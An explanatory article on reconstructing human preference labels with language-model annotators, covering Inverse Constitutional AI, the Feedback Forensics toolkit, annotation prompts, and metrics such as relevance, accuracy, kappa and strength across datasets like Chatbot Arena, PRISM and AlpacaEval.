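# Using language-model annotators to test whether a candidate objective explains human preference labels

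## Preference labels, candidate objectives and the idea of reconstruction

Preference data records which of two texts people chose, most often between two answers that language models gave to the same question. AI companies use this data to train chatbots, and public leaderboards use it to rank them. The data doesn't include the reasons for the choices. One way to check a proposed reason is to write it as an instruction, such as "select the more concise response", and give it to a language model with the same pairs of texts. Researchers then count how often the model's choices match the human ones. A close match means that the instruction reproduces the choices when that model applies it, but it is harder to tell whether the instruction also explains them.

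### Comparisons and what people do with them

A comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person, called a rater, has chosen. The record of that choice is a preference label. Some raters work for pay and follow written guidance. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert points to the instructions OpenAI wrote in 2022 for its InstructGPT raters, which give pages of advice on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Other raters are ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena, a visitor talks to two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Rating formats also differ. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no tie, while Chatbot Arena allowed ties, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the result to a chosen and a rejected response before training on it.

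The training usually goes through a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives to responses A and B to the same prompt, and the fraction converts the difference between them into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. Developers adjust the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

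Leaderboards use the same kind of label more directly. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, likens Arena to a blind taste test. The site combines votes on a great many pairs of answers into a ranking. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, so the method can be used for tasks like creative writing that have no answer key. However, the ranking does not show which definition the voters had in mind.

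### Why the reason is missing

A preference label carries one bit of information, but the two responses it compares can differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wants small classes and the liberal arts, not that the student likes names from early in the alphabet, although the choice fits both explanations. They rule out the second using background knowledge about how people decide. The standard Bradley–Terry model lacks this knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

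A trained reward model doesn't explain the preferences it was trained on. It can score any new pair, but the score is a single number that, as Lambert describes it, combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the influence of the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The basis for the score is spread across the network's weights.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which raters sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over true ones. A chatbot trained on such preference labels can pick up the same bias, and a leaderboard based on them will reward it.

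### The test on one comparison

In an invented example, the prompt asks how to keep cut basil fresh, and the rater chose Response A over Response B. Response A advises, in two sentences, standing the stems in water on the counter. Response B is a numbered list of eight tips, the third of which gives the same advice.

A researcher suspects that raters like brevity and writes this down as a candidate objective, a proposed reason for the labels phrased as an instruction. A language model, the annotator, receives the two responses and the objective. It does not see the label and is not asked which response is better. It votes A, B or "not applicable".

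| Candidate objective | Annotator's vote | Rater's label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select the more concise response | A | A | match |
| Select the response with a numbered list | B | A | mismatch |
| Select the response that declines to answer | not applicable | A | no result |

A single match is almost no evidence for an objective, since an annotator that guessed at random would match about half the labels. Researchers therefore test the same objective on hundreds or thousands of comparisons and measure the proportion of matches. Findeis and colleagues tested the numbered-list objective on 7,490 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with raters from many demographic groups. The annotator's votes matched 71.6% of the labels on the comparisons where it judged the objective to apply.

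### The formal problem and a way to attack it

One objective rarely covers a whole dataset, so Findeis and colleagues state the problem for a list of them, which they call a constitution. The Inverse Constitutional AI problem is to find

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\mathrm{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\,\}$$

where $c$ is a constitution of at most $n$ objectives in plain language, $p_o$ stands for the original labels, and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ produces when it chooses according to $c$. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of labels are the same.

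Without the limit $n$, one could write a separate objective for every comparison ("on the basil question, select the short answer"), reach 100% agreement and learn nothing. The limit makes the task one of compression, because a handful of sentences must account for thousands of choices, and some will not fit. Agreement depends on both the constitution and the model $M$, since another model may interpret the same sentences differently. Findeis places the problem within inverse reinforcement learning, an older project that tries to infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour.

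Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences. The algorithm that Findeis and colleagues propose is a practical shortcut in five steps.

1. Propose. A language model sees one comparison with its label and writes short rules that could explain the choice. It does this under two prompts by default, one of which asks only for faults that a rater might have been selecting for.
2. Cluster. A second model turns each rule into a vector, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard algorithm (k-means) sorts the vectors into groups.
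3. Sample. The program keeps one rule from each group at random and drops the near-duplicates.
4. Test. The annotator votes on every comparison by every remaining rule, and the program counts the correct, incorrect and "not relevant" votes.
5. Filter. The program throws out rules that do not help, and rules that apply to less than 10% of the data. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

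The ranking in the last step weighs accuracy against breadth. Suppose that, out of 1,000 comparisons, one rule draws 200 votes, 150 of them correct, and another draws 900, 480 of them correct. Subtracting incorrect votes from correct ones gives the narrower rule 100 and the broader one 60, so the narrower one ranks higher. If it had drawn only 80 votes, it could have scored at most 80, and the 10% limit would have removed it anyway.

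Once the constitution is written, a model is given all of it and chooses a response in each comparison, preferably in comparisons that weren't used to write it. AlpacaEval has 648 comparisons, each labelled by four raters. Findeis and colleagues mostly built constitutions from 65 of these comparisons and tested the constitutions on 65 others.

The procedure seems to work because of its testing and filtering steps. When Findeis and colleagues removed both, performance fell on all four datasets they tried, and by more than in any other ablation. Without these steps, the constitutions did no better than chance where the labels went against the language model's own preferences. Three of the four datasets were artificial and had only 30 comparisons each, so the sizes of the drops are not very reliable. The result is not very surprising, because a language model that has seen which response won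 can give a plausible reason for almost any choice, and only checking those reasons against other comparisons shows which ones apply more generally.

### Where candidate objectives come from

The test works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the objective, so a researcher can write a one-sentence hypothesis and test it. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for this use. The toolkit includes a list of traits compiled by hand from published studies, online discussion of how chatbots behave and earlier automatic searches, and users can substitute their own. Among the listed traits, raters' choices in Chatbot Arena data were most strongly associated with structured formatting, greater length and less conciseness.

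A hand-made list of objectives will miss whatever its makers did not think of, so researchers have also used language models to propose them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* asks a model about one labelled comparison at a time. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) does much the same with GPT-4o, and reports that asking the model to explain a choice it had already seen worked better than asking it to make the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues have their model argue for both options without seeing any choice at this stage, then use further prompts to condense the arguments into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as how far an action protects privacy. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, add a repair step, in which a model rewrites a middling objective after seeing examples where the objective succeeded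 and where it failed.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* starts from a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. This network breaks down a model's internal representation of a text into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. This distinction applies to every method here, because if no two responses in a dataset differ in politeness, the labels cannot show whether raters care about it, however good the objective is.

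### Origin of the idea

The name plays on Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022 in which a language model criticised and revised its own answers according to a short constitution of 16 single-sentence prompts. After the model was trained on the revisions, an AI, rather than people, ranked its answers, and the rankings were used to train a reward model. Constitutional AI therefore uses principles to produce labels, and the inverse problem is to infer principles from labels.

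Two groups independently arrived at this reversal, and at the same name for it, in 2024. Kostolansky's MIT master's thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), sorted labelled comparisons into clusters and asked GPT-4 Turbo for the principle behind each cluster. Findeis and colleagues point out that the thesis defines the problem as deriving principles from labels and leaves out reconstructing the labels, which is central to their own definition. The thesis does include a similar check. For each principle, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose between unlabelled responses in 30 comparisons from the same cluster. Average accuracy per run was between 51.7% and 68.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

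Kostolansky judged that the clustering had failed, because the clusters formed around topics of conversation rather than preferences. One of his suggestions for later work was to write a principle for each comparison first and then cluster the principles. Findeis and colleagues used that order in work they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The broader practice of generating candidate rules and then measuring how much of the data each one fits comes from rule learning, a branch of machine learning that predates language models. With language models, the rules can be ordinary sentences.

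### Three meanings of "explains the labels"

Saying that an objective explains a set of labels can mean that it predicts them, that it summarises them, or that it was the raters' reason for choosing them. The test directly measures only prediction, so the other two claims need further argument.

A reward model can predict labels, but its predictions don't come with reasons in words. A summary has to be short and readable, and it has to cover a good part of the data. An objective that applies to only 3% of comparisons summarises very little, even if it is nearly always right on them. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, so a good summary is not necessarily the only one.

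Kostolansky encountered a small version of this when he had a model relabel existing comparisons, using a principle about helpfulness for some and one about harmlessness for others. Both principles often favoured the same response. No method can tell from such a label which principle produced it, even though in this case one of the two was known to have done so.

The gap is wider with human raters. The person who preferred the short basil answer may have wanted brevity, or may have spotted a mistake in tip six. Findeis and colleagues generated some constitutions from AlpacaEval that tell the annotator to prefer verbose or redundant responses, but they doubt that any rater consciously followed such a rule. They say their method shows correlation, not causation. *Feedback Forensics* uses "encouraged" in the same limited sense, to mean that the choices correlate with a trait, whatever the raters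 intended. The correlation is still useful to someone about to train a chatbot on the data, because the model can learn from the labels to pad its answers even if the raters never preferred padding.

Identifying the raters' own reasons requires evidence besides the labels. Findeis calls for datasets in which raters declare their principles, so that researchers can compare these with the recovered ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues have tried something similar. After each choice, their participants saw a few of the model's inferences about their tastes, which they could confirm or correct. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, using the corrections improved predictions of choices the model had not yet seen. This suggests that people can provide information about their preferences that is missing from their choices alone. Some corrections may still misstate the cause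 of a choice, since people can be wrong about their own reasons too.

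## How the annotator turns an objective into votes

### One annotation call

For the basil comparison, the test takes one request to a language model. Findeis and colleagues print the wording they used in an appendix to *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The request first describes the model as an expert whose job is to check which sample to select under the given rules. It then gives the two responses, headed Sample A and Sample B, and a numbered list of candidate objectives. The model must answer in JSON, a format that a program can read, with one entry for each objective. For the objectives about brevity, numbered lists and refusals, a correct reply would be `{0: "A", 1: "B", 2: "None"}`.

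The request leaves out the rater's label, because a model that knew which response had won might interpret the objective to fit the label. It also has no separate place for the user's question, so the annotator sees the question only if the dataset stores it in the same text as each response. This doesn't matter for an objective about length, but for one such as "select the response that follows the requested format", an annotator without the question has to guess what the user requested.

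Under the remaining instructions, the model must vote on every objective, even if it is unsure, and may not call a tie. It answers "None" when an objective does not apply to the two responses.

### Ties and objectives that do not apply

If both responses decline to answer, the objective "select the response that refuses to answer" fits both equally. The original prompt has no good option for this case. In the current version of *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues added a "Both" option, which the annotator may use if an objective is categorical and both responses meet it. The toolkit excludes "Both" and "None" when it calculates agreement with the labels. The "Both" option still helps, because without it the model might pick one of the two refusals arbitrarily, and the program would count that as a real vote.

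The prompt that Clifford and colleagues used encourages the model to vote. It instructs the model to be decisive, to answer "None" only if a rule truly cannot apply to either text, and otherwise to choose the response that "fits better overall". An annotator with these instructions will probably vote on many comparisons where the objective barely separates the responses, and the word "overall" allows the model's own preferences to decide the doubtful ones. An objective that applies to 40% of comparisons under this prompt might apply to far fewer under the other two, so it is hard to compare how often objectives apply across papers.

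### Choosing by a whole constitution

Findeis and colleagues wrote two prompts that ask a model to choose between two responses using a full constitution. Both tell the model to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random where they don't. After the two responses, the second prompt repeats this instruction in stronger terms and tells the model not to follow its own opinion.

They used the first prompt on synthetic data and AlpacaEval, and they describe it as relying on the model's learned knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution. Although the prompt asks for a random choice, this description is probably realistic, because language models are poor at choosing randomly. A reply that contains only "(a)" or "(b)" doesn't show whether the choice came from a rule, chance or the model's own preferences. They wrote the second prompt to bring out differences between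 individual users' constitutions, which may be small enough for the model's general knowledge to hide. It discourages the use of that knowledge, but the replies don't show how far the model complied. Voting on one objective at a time avoids this problem because every "None" is visible.

| Prompt | What the model receives | Possible answers | If the objectives don't settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
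| Voting, *Inverse Constitutional AI* | two responses, several objectives | A, B or None for each objective | None |
| Voting, *Feedback Forensics* | two responses, several objectives | A, B, Both or None for each objective | Both or None |
| Voting, Clifford and colleagues | two responses, several objectives | A, B or None for each objective | the better overall fit; None only as a last resort |
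| Whole constitution, first version | two responses, one constitution | (a) or (b) | a random choice |
| Whole constitution, second version | two responses, one constitution | (a) or (b) | a random choice, with a warning against the model's own opinion |

The default annotator, which serves as a baseline, gets no objective. Its prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo contains an instruction to choose the preferred output, "which can be subjective", and a worked example that ranks a plain description of an ophthalmologist above a joke about one.

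### Comparing instead of scoring

Findeis and colleagues argue that asking the annotator which of two responses is friendlier is often easier than asking it to score each one for friendliness from 1 to 10 and comparing the scores. The annotator only has to compare two responses, without keeping its scores consistent across thousands of them. Its vote also has the same form as a preference label, so a program can match the two directly.

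However, a vote doesn't record how much better one response meets the objective, or whether either meets it well. A response that is three words shorter than its rival gets the same vote for concision as one that is three pages shorter, even if both responses are long-winded. Some datasets record how strongly a rater preferred a response, or whether a tie was between two good answers or two bad ones. *Feedback Forensics* discards this detail so that it can treat many datasets alike.

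### Several objectives in one request

The two responses usually take up much more of a request than an objective does. Suppose the responses total 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and each objective is 15 tokens. Excluding the fixed instructions, testing 40 objectives separately would send the model 40 × 815 = 32,600 tokens for every comparison, while putting all 40 into one request would send 800 + 600 = 1,400.

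When a model votes on several objectives in one reply, the votes may influence one another. The model generates its reply in order, so each vote becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. After voting B on "more detailed", it may be more likely to vote A on "more concise" than if it had seen that objective alone. Findeis and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this kind of anchoring by Stureborg and colleagues. They expect the effect to be weaker for comparisons than for scores, and they consider their own results reliable enough. Those results are only indirect evidence, because a set of votes can reconstruct the labels fairly well even if some votes depended on others. A direct check would compare votes from a joint request with votes from separate requests on the same comparisons.

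Anchoring would do the most harm when researchers study how objectives relate to each other. In Chatbot Arena data, votes for factual correctness tended to go to the same response as votes for structured formatting, length, examples and confidence. Findeis and colleagues think these links are often real but that the annotator's biases may exaggerate them. Putting the objectives in the same request could contribute to any exaggeration.

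### Response order

A language model may favour the first or second response regardless of what the responses contain. *Feedback Forensics* therefore shuffles the order before each request and translates the vote back afterwards, so an annotator that always answered "A" would match about half the labels. Shuffling prevents this bias from looking like evidence for an objective, but it doesn't correct individual votes. Clifford and colleagues deal with position effects by swapping A and B in their data and flipping the votes to match.

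The shuffling also affects how researchers should allow for chance. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share that chance alone would produce. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse. Statisticians usually estimate $p_e$ from how often each side picks each position. This goes wrong when one side never saw the stored order.

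The error can be large in MultiPref, a dataset with several labels for every comparison. In 77% of its labels, the preferred response is the one stored second. If the annotator's votes for "more concise" go to the response stored first 80% of the time, the usual estimate of chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 0.34. If those votes match 30% of the labels, kappa is −0.06, which looks like no relationship. But the annotator saw the responses in random order, so its votes depended on the text, not the position, and $p_e$ should be 0.5. Kappa is then −0.40, a clear sign that raters preferred the less concise response.

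Those vote shares are invented, but the effect in real data was similar. Findeis and colleagues define strength as kappa multiplied by the share of comparisons on which the annotator chose a side. The strength of concision in MultiPref was −0.29 with chance agreement fixed at 0.5, but −0.06 with chance agreement estimated the usual way.

### Repeated votes

The toolkit can also collect several votes on the same comparison, using differently worded prompts, and combine them by majority or by requiring unanimity. Under the unanimity rule, a split vote counts as "not applicable". This filters out votes that depend on the prompt's wording or on chance variation between runs, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. It also takes more requests and leaves fewer usable votes.

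### Agreement with people

The test relies on the annotator choosing as "more polite" the response that a person would also call more polite. Findeis and colleagues found no earlier study of whether language models can judge traits like politeness, so they ran their own.

Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 random Chatbot Arena comparisons on ten objectives. In an earlier run of the toolkit, with GPT-4o-mini as annotator, these were the five objectives that raters' choices most favoured and the five they most disfavoured. For each objective, the labellers first decided whether it applied and, if it did, which response showed it more. They could not see the models' votes. Afterwards they merged their answers. If only one of them thought the objective applied, they used that person's choice. If they chose opposite responses, they recorded the objective as not applicable.

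They then measured how often each annotator agreed with the merged set about whether an objective applied, and how often the two chose the same response when both marked the objective as applicable. Random answers would score 50% on either measure.

| Annotator | Agreement on whether the objective applies | Agreement on the response | Lowest agreement on the response for any objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
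| GPT-4o-mini, unanimous votes | 71% | 88% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, unanimous votes | 79% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, unanimous votes | 78% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, unanimous votes | 80% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, single vote | 80% | 88% | 64% |
| The two people with each other | 82% | 88% | 50% |

For their main experiments, they used Gemini-2.5-Flash with a single vote to limit cost. Repeated voting tripled the price, and GPT-5-mini generated many reasoning tokens before each answer. They recommend GPT-5-mini or a larger model, with repeated votes, to anyone who can afford it. Their main results therefore come from the annotator with the 88% figure, not the one with 95%.

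The two people also agreed with each other 88% of the time. Comparing the two figures makes the cheap annotator look better than it is, because merging the two people's labels removed the hardest cases. When they chose opposite responses, the merged set recorded "not applicable", so the annotator could not lose a point on the choice. The researchers also used the same 101 comparisons to select an annotator and to evaluate it, but this probably inflated the result only slightly because there were so few candidates.

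The annotator's agreement with people varies widely between objectives, which the averages don't show. A single vote from Gemini-2.5-Flash matched the people's choice 95% of the time on both verbosity and concision, but only 64% of the time on factual correctness, even though the two people agreed with each other on 90% of the correctness choices. The annotator can judge length from the text alone but has to know the facts to judge correctness. *Feedback Forensics* lists factual correctness among the five traits that Chatbot Arena raters most encouraged, and that finding deserves less confidence than the one about length. Some of the perfect scores are also weak evidence, because a few objectives, such as refusing to answer, rarely separated the two responses. The tables grey out entries based on three or fewer comparisons, but the average gives them the same weight as the rest.

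People and models both found it harder to decide whether an objective applied. The two labellers agreed on this 78% of the time for politeness, but kappa was only 0.09, because both marked it "not applicable" so often that chance alone would produce most of the agreement. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with the people on whether "more verbose" applied in 82% of comparisons, but on whether "more concise" applied in only 59%, and in 42% under the unanimity rule. Verbosity and concision are not exact opposites, since a long answer can still be economical for what it covers, but a gap this wide suggests that the model applies different standards to the two objectives.

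### Agreement between models

If an objective has a clear meaning, two competent annotators should cast the same votes when they apply it. Clifford and colleagues tested this with six models: DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. They took ten objectives proposed by each model, 60 in all, and had every model apply all 60 to vote on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

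Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether an objective applied. When both labelled it as applicable, they chose the same response 72.2% of the time. The paper's introduction gives this second figure as 73.0%, but that is the result for another set of objectives, which had been through the repair step. The results section gives 72.2%, which matches the average of about 72% across the 15 pairs of models in the paper's table.

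Clifford and colleagues also had the same model vote on the same objectives more than once. Its votes matched 87.0% of the time on whether an objective applied and 80.5% of the time on which response to choose. These rates are surprisingly low given that all the requests used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always produce its most probable next token and repeated runs should be nearly identical. Commercial models are not perfectly repeatable even then, but one would not expect a fifth of the votes on responses to change.

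Different models agreed on 72.2% of votes and disagreed on 27.8%, while a single model disagreed with itself on 19.5%. Most of the disagreement would therefore occur with one model, and switching models adds only the remaining 8.3 points, or about 30% of the total. Clifford and colleagues call this 30% a substantial portion and attribute it to real differences in how models interpret the text. Such differences probably exist, since the margins of error of the two disagreement rates don't overlap.

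Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat favoured the same response 79.9% of the time, almost as often as one model agreed with itself. Every pair that included GPT-5.4-nano, which Clifford and colleagues call the weakest of the six, agreed between 65% and 68% of the time. Leaving that model out raises average agreement to about 75%.

Part of the problem is that some of the objectives, which language models wrote, are vague. One objective proposed for AlpacaEval reads "Select the response that emphasizes mood-setting elements", and two careful people might well disagree about how to apply it. The ten objectives in the human study were shorter and more familiar. The voting prompt may have lowered agreement too. It allowed "None" only when an objective could not apply, so the models probably voted on some comparisons where the responses barely differed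 on the objective.

Better wording has not solved this so far. After the repair step, agreement on the response was 73.0%, within the margin of error of the earlier figure, and agreement on whether an objective applied fell to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the repaired objectives are less ambiguous but more complicated, and they attribute most of the fall to GPT-5.4-nano. Many repaired objectives contain exceptions. For example, one is to give concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity", and an annotator can check that condition only if it has seen the prompt.

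### A second annotator from another developer

*Feedback Forensics* includes a larger check with a newer model, Claude-Haiku-4.5. Findeis and colleagues had used Gemini-2.5-Flash to describe the style of chatbots that included other Gemini models, and they wanted to know whether an annotator from another company would describe them the same way. They had ten chatbots answer 500 prompts and paired each answer with one from GPT-4o. Both annotators then voted on all 4,971 usable comparisons by 40 objectives. Strength here measures agreement between the votes and the chatbot's identity, so a value near 1 means the chatbot nearly always showed the trait more than GPT-4o did.

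The results stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the annotator. For each objective, they ranked the ten chatbots by strength under both annotators and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. The median was 0.83, compared with 0.93 when they resampled the votes of a single annotator. When an effect was statistically significant under both annotators, its direction was the same 95.5% of the time.

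Individual results differed much more between annotators. For casual language, GPT-5.1-Chat had a strength of 0.03 under the Gemini annotator and 0.63 under the Claude one. Favouring a model from the same family can't explain this gap, since the chatbot came from neither company. Findeis and colleagues replaced casual language in one of the paper's figures with an objective on which the annotators agreed more. For politeness, the two annotators gave Gemini-2.5-Pro strengths with opposite signs, 0.47 and −0.22.

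Both annotators rated Gemini-2.5-Pro as much more verbose than GPT-4o, with strengths of 0.74 and 0.75, but for concision the Gemini annotator gave −0.45 and the Claude annotator −0.76. In the human study, Gemini-2.5-Flash nearly always picked the right response for concision but often disagreed with people about when the objective applied. The same weakness would explain the gap between the two annotators, because each "None" answer moves the strength closer to zero.

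Findeis and colleagues advise using a second annotator from another model family to confirm any difference between chatbot families on a single trait. This also makes sense when comparing the votes with human labels, because errors in the votes change an objective's score. The extra check is affordable, since all the new annotations for the current version of the paper cost slightly less than $150.

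## Restricting the test to comparisons where the objective applies

For each objective, the annotator votes for A or B on some comparisons and marks the rest "None". Researchers have to decide how to treat the "None" comparisons before they can calculate a score. Findeis et al. and Clifford et al. both exclude them from the accuracy figure and report separately how often the objective applied.

### What guessing does to the score

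Suppose an objective applies to 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and the annotator's votes match the label in 160 of those 200. That is 80% agreement, well above the 50% expected from guessing. If the annotator also had to choose on the other 800 comparisons, it would be guessing and would match about 400 of them. Overall agreement would then be about 560 out of 1,000, or 56%.

An objective that applied to all 1,000 comparisons and matched 560 labels would also score 56%. A researcher therefore can't tell from this score alone whether they have found a strong preference in a fifth of the data or a weak one throughout it.

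Forcing a choice also lets the model's own preferences influence its labels again, since language models rarely guess at random. If raters share those preferences, the score rises for a reason unrelated to the objective.

### Relevance, accuracy, kappa and strength

Take $n$ comparisons, and let $m$ be the number of votes that match the label and $w$ the number that don't. Relevance is the share of comparisons on which the annotator votes for one response over the other. Accuracy on relevant comparisons is the share of those votes that match:

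$$r = \frac{m+w}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{m}{m+w}$$

"None", "Both" and failed replies all lower relevance but don't affect accuracy. Clifford and colleagues call relevance "coverage". *Feedback Forensics* calls accuracy "agreement", but in the toolkit's code this measure is named "accuracy", and "agreement" is a different measure that divides by all votes, including ties. "Agreement" figures copied from the software are therefore not comparable with those in the paper.

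With chance agreement fixed at 0.5, because the annotator sees the responses in random order, the formula for Cohen's kappa becomes very simple:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-0.5}{1-0.5} = 2a-1$$

An accuracy of 75%, for example, gives a kappa of 0.5. In this setting, kappa only rescales accuracy so that chance performance scores zero. It adds no information and ranks objectives in the same order.

Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance, which simplifies to a difference between two counts:

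$$s = \kappa r = \left(\frac{2m}{m+w}-1\right)\frac{m+w}{n} = \frac{m-w}{n}$$

The original Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm ranks objectives by the numerator, $m-w$, so both measures give the same order on the same votes.

Strength also converts directly into the score that an objective would get if someone flipped a coin for every comparison where it didn't apply. The votes contribute $ra$ and the coin contributes half of the remaining share:

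$$\text{overall accuracy} = ra + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac12 + r\left(a-\frac12\right) = \frac12+\frac{s}{2}$$

If the objective applies to 20% of comparisons and matches the label in 80% of those, its strength is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and its overall accuracy is 56%, as before. This conversion assumes that random coin flips decide the remaining comparisons. It fails if a language model decides them using its own preferences, which may match the labels much more or much less than half the time.

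Kappa can't exceed 1, so strength can't exceed relevance. An objective that applies to 10% of comparisons can therefore raise overall accuracy to at most 55%, and only if it is right every time it applies. An objective that applies to half the comparisons can reach 55% overall with 60% accuracy on that half, and one that applies to all of them needs only 55%.

All of this depends on fixing chance agreement at 0.5. The usual estimate, which distorted the results for MultiPref, fails when the toolkit is describing a chatbot instead of a group of raters. The "label" is then the chatbot's own response, which the data file always stores in the same position. If the annotator votes for that position 70% of the time, observed agreement is 0.7. The usual estimate of chance agreement is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3, which is also 0.7, so kappa is zero. Findeis and colleagues got zero or an undefined value for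 all 400 pairings of ten chatbots with 40 traits. On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where the stored order is random, the choice hardly matters because the estimate stayed within 0.013 of 0.5 for every trait.

### Numbered lists and long answers

Accuracy and strength differ enough to change which objective looks more important. Findeis and colleagues tested for a set of possible biases in three datasets, using GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. The relevance and accuracy figures below are theirs, and the last two columns come from the formulas above.

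| Dataset | "Select the response that…" | Relevance | Accuracy | Strength | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | provides a numbered list format | 17.7% | 71.6% | 0.08 | 53.8% |
| PRISM | is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 96.9% | 57.7% | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | provides a numbered list format | 45.5% | 62.3% | 0.11 | 55.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% | 0.14 | 56.9% |
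| AlpacaEval | provides a numbered list format | 12.2% | 73.4% | 0.06 | 52.9% |
| AlpacaEval | is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80.4% | 52.2% | 0.04 | 51.8% |

On PRISM, the list objective is about 14 percentage points more accurate than the length objective, but the length objective is nearly twice as strong. Out of 7,490 comparisons, the list objective drew roughly 949 correct votes and 377 incorrect ones, a surplus of about 570. The length objective drew about 4,190 correct and 3,070 incorrect, a surplus of about 1,120. Its surplus is larger because it drew over five times as many votes.

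The objective that applies to more comparisons doesn't always have the higher strength. On AlpacaEval, length barely beat chance, and the list objective scored higher on both measures even though it applied to only an eighth of the comparisons.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict as many PRISM labels as possible with one rule should use the rule of choosing the longer answer. A developer who worries that a chatbot will learn to turn everything into a list should use the 71.6% figure, because it covers the comparisons where one response had more of a numbered list than the other.

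The length objective also has a built-in disadvantage on accuracy. Almost any two responses differ in length, so the annotator can nearly always choose one, even when the difference is a few words that no rater would notice. Those votes probably match the human labels only about half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. An objective about numbered lists is less affected, because few pairs differ only slightly in whether they contain one.

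### The traits that Chatbot Arena voters encouraged

*Feedback Forensics* reports strength as its main measure. Findeis and colleagues applied their list of 40 traits to 10,000 English conversations that Chatbot Arena collected between June and August 2024. These are the five traits with the highest strength. Accuracy is calculated from each trait's kappa value, and overall accuracy from its strength.

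| Trait | Relevance | Accuracy | Strength | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 | 58.5% |
| More verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 | 58% |
| More factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| More examples | 42% | 62% | 0.10 | 55% |
| More confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 | 55% |

The overall accuracies are low. Someone who always picked the better-formatted answer, and flipped a coin when neither was better formatted, would match 58.5% of the votes, compared with 50% for flipping a coin every time. The other traits add less, and the gains can't be summed because a well-formatted answer is often also the longer one. "Most encouraged" therefore means the strongest of 40 fairly weak relationships. These relationships can still matter for training, because a reward model is trained on many thousands of comparisons and can learn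 from a small, consistent preference.

The table also shows that objectives can have similar strengths despite differing in accuracy and in how often they apply. Factual correctness has the highest accuracy of the five, but the annotator found a difference in correctness in only 30% of comparisons. Verbosity has the lowest accuracy but applies to almost every comparison.

In an appendix, Findeis and colleagues recalculated these results without multiplying by relevance. The most encouraged trait became "is more offensive", with a kappa of 0.74, and structured formatting, which applied to 7,082 of the 10,000 comparisons, ranked below it. The offensiveness trait applied to only 70 comparisons, and voters chose the more offensive response in about 61 of them. With the relevance weighting, its strength is 0.005, which corresponds to an overall accuracy of 50.3%. Findeis and colleagues kept the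 weighting as the default because they think most users learn more about a dataset from widely relevant traits, although rarer ones can be interesting.

That seems reasonable for a summary table, but the offensiveness result is probably not a fluke, since a coin would almost never land the same way 61 times in 70. Perhaps some users asked for something crude and voted for the model that complied. The relationship is reversed in the other two datasets, with a kappa of −0.70 in MultiPref and −0.43 in PRISM. This disagreement is almost invisible in the strength values, which are within about 0.01 of zero in all three datasets, as they would be if raters didn't care about offensiveness. A strength near zero can mean that the objective rarely applies, or that it applies often and is right half the time. Distinguishing these cases requires separate figures for relevance and accuracy.

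### Perfect scores on very few comparisons

Other rare objectives score well only by chance. In the bias study in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, three objectives had 100% accuracy on AlpacaEval, but two of them each applied to just one of its 648 comparisons (0.2%), and the third applied to three (0.5%). Their accuracy was much lower on the larger datasets.

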